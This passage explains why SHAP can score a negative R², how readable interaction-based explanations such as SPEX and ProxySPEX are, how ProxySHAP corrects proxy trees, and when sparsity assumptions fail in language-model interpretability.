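ProxySPEX outperformed the Lasso even with few masks, improving R² by roughly 15 to 25% on average, and its lead grew with the number of masks. Removing the units it selected also changed the output over 20% more. ProxySPEX selects these units by solving an optimisation problem over all the terms, since one unit's effect depends on which others are gone and picking the highest scores would ignore this.

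### Why SHAP can score below zero

An explanation with an R² of zero predicts no better than the average output would. SHAP scored −17.31 on the longest reviews, so its squared error was about 18 times the variance of the outputs. Kang and colleagues call the low scores unsurprising, since Shapley values are meant to divide up the output, not to predict it on random masks.

Even exact Shapley values can have a negative R². In the "never fails" example, the SHAP formula starts at the baseline output of 2 and adds 2 for each word kept:

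| Words kept | Model | SHAP formula | Best linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| only "never" | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| only "fails" | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| both | 6 | 6 | 2 |

SHAP is exact for the empty and full inputs, as local accuracy requires, but it is off by 8 in the two rows between them, and its R² is −0.78. The best linear fit also gives each word a weight of 2 and differs from SHAP only in its starting value. Its R² is still only 0.11, because most of the variation comes from the interaction.

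In long texts, a wrong starting value can reduce R² much more. With 1,000 words, about 95% of random masks keep between 469 and 531 words, so the outputs may vary little from mask to mask. Suppose the output is 0 for the empty text and 4 for the full text. SHAP then predicts about 2 when half the words are missing. If the actual outputs average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, SHAP's predictions are too high by 1 on average. Even if SHAP predicted the differences between masks perfectly, its R² would be −15.

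Sampling error probably lowers the scores further. Kang and colleagues estimated the Shapley values with KernelSHAP, using 43,008 masks for more than 1,000 words. That is at most about 43 masks per word, well below the 100 per unit in the estimator benchmark described earlier. Their results don't separate this error from the mismatch between Shapley values and the test. The negative scores show that SHAP is unsuitable for predicting the output when half of the text is missing, but they don't show that the attributions were miscalculated.

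Almost none of the random masks for a long text resemble the original, so an explanation with a high R² on those masks may still be wrong about the effect of deleting one sentence from an otherwise complete document. A user who cares about such small changes needs test masks that remove only a few units.

### Can people read the interactions?

ProxySPEX needed about 200 terms to preserve the R² of its full set. For film reviews of more than 1,024 words, SPEX used only 82 terms on average, but that is still several times the 19 bars in the longest SHAP explanations in the experiments on readers.

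Each term is also harder to read than an ordinary attribution. Few people can make sense of a parity term, such as a rule that raises the score when the text contains an even number of five particular words. AND terms are easier to understand, and software can convert parity terms into them, but a single parity term for five words becomes 31 AND terms and a constant.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that going through interactions by hand can be slow, and Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to parse than single attributions. Bin Yu, a co-author of both papers, returned to the problem in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026), which grades explanation methods on five levels of evidence. SPEX got partial credit on three levels, but no credit for giving different users a clear and shared understanding of the result.

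Sanchez and Yu also question SPEX's comparison with human judgments. Annotators had marked which sentences in HotpotQA were necessary to answer each question, and SPEX's top interactions matched these sentences better than other indices' top interactions did. But the annotators had not recorded how the sentences worked together. The match is therefore good evidence that SPEX finds relevant sentences, but it does not test whether a person can understand the interactions.

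A single strong interaction can still be easy to use. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, SPEX's most important set of three sentences was the same three that people had marked. A reader who wants to know which facts the model combined can ignore the remaining terms.

Another example is a modified trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, answered incorrectly 92% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative attributions to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among four words, the two occurrences of "trolley" plus "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the original problem. The interaction makes this explanation more plausible than the separate attributions do, but doesn't prove it.

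A user can test such an idea by changing the input. Llama-3.2-3B got the same puzzle right only 12% of the time, and SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, a remark that pulling the lever might cause physical strain. When Kang and colleagues removed that sentence, accuracy rose to 21%, even though the remark should make the right answer easier to find.

Users who want a shorter list can also calculate Shapley values from the parity terms, as Fumagalli and colleagues do in OddSHAP. But this again gives one number per unit, and both "never" and "fails" would still be scored as praise.

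### ProxySHAP and the cost of correcting the trees

ProxySPEX explains the trees it fits, which may differ from the original model. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) proposes ProxySHAP, which can correct for this difference. Like RegressionMSR, ProxySHAP fits boosted trees and estimates a correction, but for interactions instead of attributions to single features.

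ProxySHAP also extracts the interactions from the trees faster. ProxySPEX's conversion can take on the order of 4ᵈ steps for a tree of depth d, or about a million at depth 10, while ProxySHAP's calculation takes polynomial time. Thies and colleagues report that, across 54 data sets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX or KernelSHAP-IQ, an extension of KernelSHAP to interactions. ProxySHAP remained practical with more than 1,000 features.

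However, the correction works poorly for large inputs. For sets of k units out of n, the upper bound on its variance grows in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of masks. With 1,000 units, a reliable correction for triples would therefore need far more than a million masks. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 units. The correction also gives nearly every set a non-zero score, including nearly all of the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 units. The uncorrected version returns far fewer interactions, because it only includes units that occur together on a path through a tree, but it keeps any error in the trees.

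As with the estimators of Shapley values, the exact answers for most large inputs in this benchmark come from tree models, which may favour a method that fits trees. ProxySHAP also did well on neural networks, but mostly with few enough units to try every mask. For CLIP, a model that compares images with text, Thies and colleagues had 60 to 72 units and no exact answers, so they added and removed units in order of importance and measured the effect on the output. ProxySHAP without its correction did better than ProxySPEX, and the correction took about ten times as long without improving the result.

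### When a few terms are not enough

SPEX and ProxySPEX both rely on a small number of terms accounting for most of the output. Ren and colleagues prove that a network has relatively few important AND terms if no interaction involves more than a certain number of units, the average output rises as more of the input becomes visible, and the model's confidence doesn't fall too sharply when parts are missing. They also find few strong interactions in several kinds of network, and almost none among large sets of words in three early language models. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) finds that most interactions in language models are close to zero.

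The conditions are plausible for many classifiers, but "never fails" breaks the second one because the average score is 2 with neither word, −4 with one and 6 with both. A model can still have few important terms when a condition fails, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

Repeated information is a harder case. The earlier model with twenty copies of one clue simply returns 1 if at least one copy is present. Yet writing this rule as AND terms takes 1,048,575 of them, all equally large. Parity terms don't help either, because every coefficient except the constant is only about one millionth. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that interactions among many units can occur in special cases, and argue that a simple effect can summarise them. But a program that searches only for a few large AND or parity terms will not find that summary.

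SPEX can also fail when there are many weak effects, even without any interactions. Suppose 1,000 words each raise the score by the same small amount. A linear regression with enough masks would recover these effects exactly, but SPEX would have to sort 1,000 equally large terms into 256 bins, where each term has only a 2% chance of being alone. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail without sparsity, and a low R² on new masks would reveal the failure.
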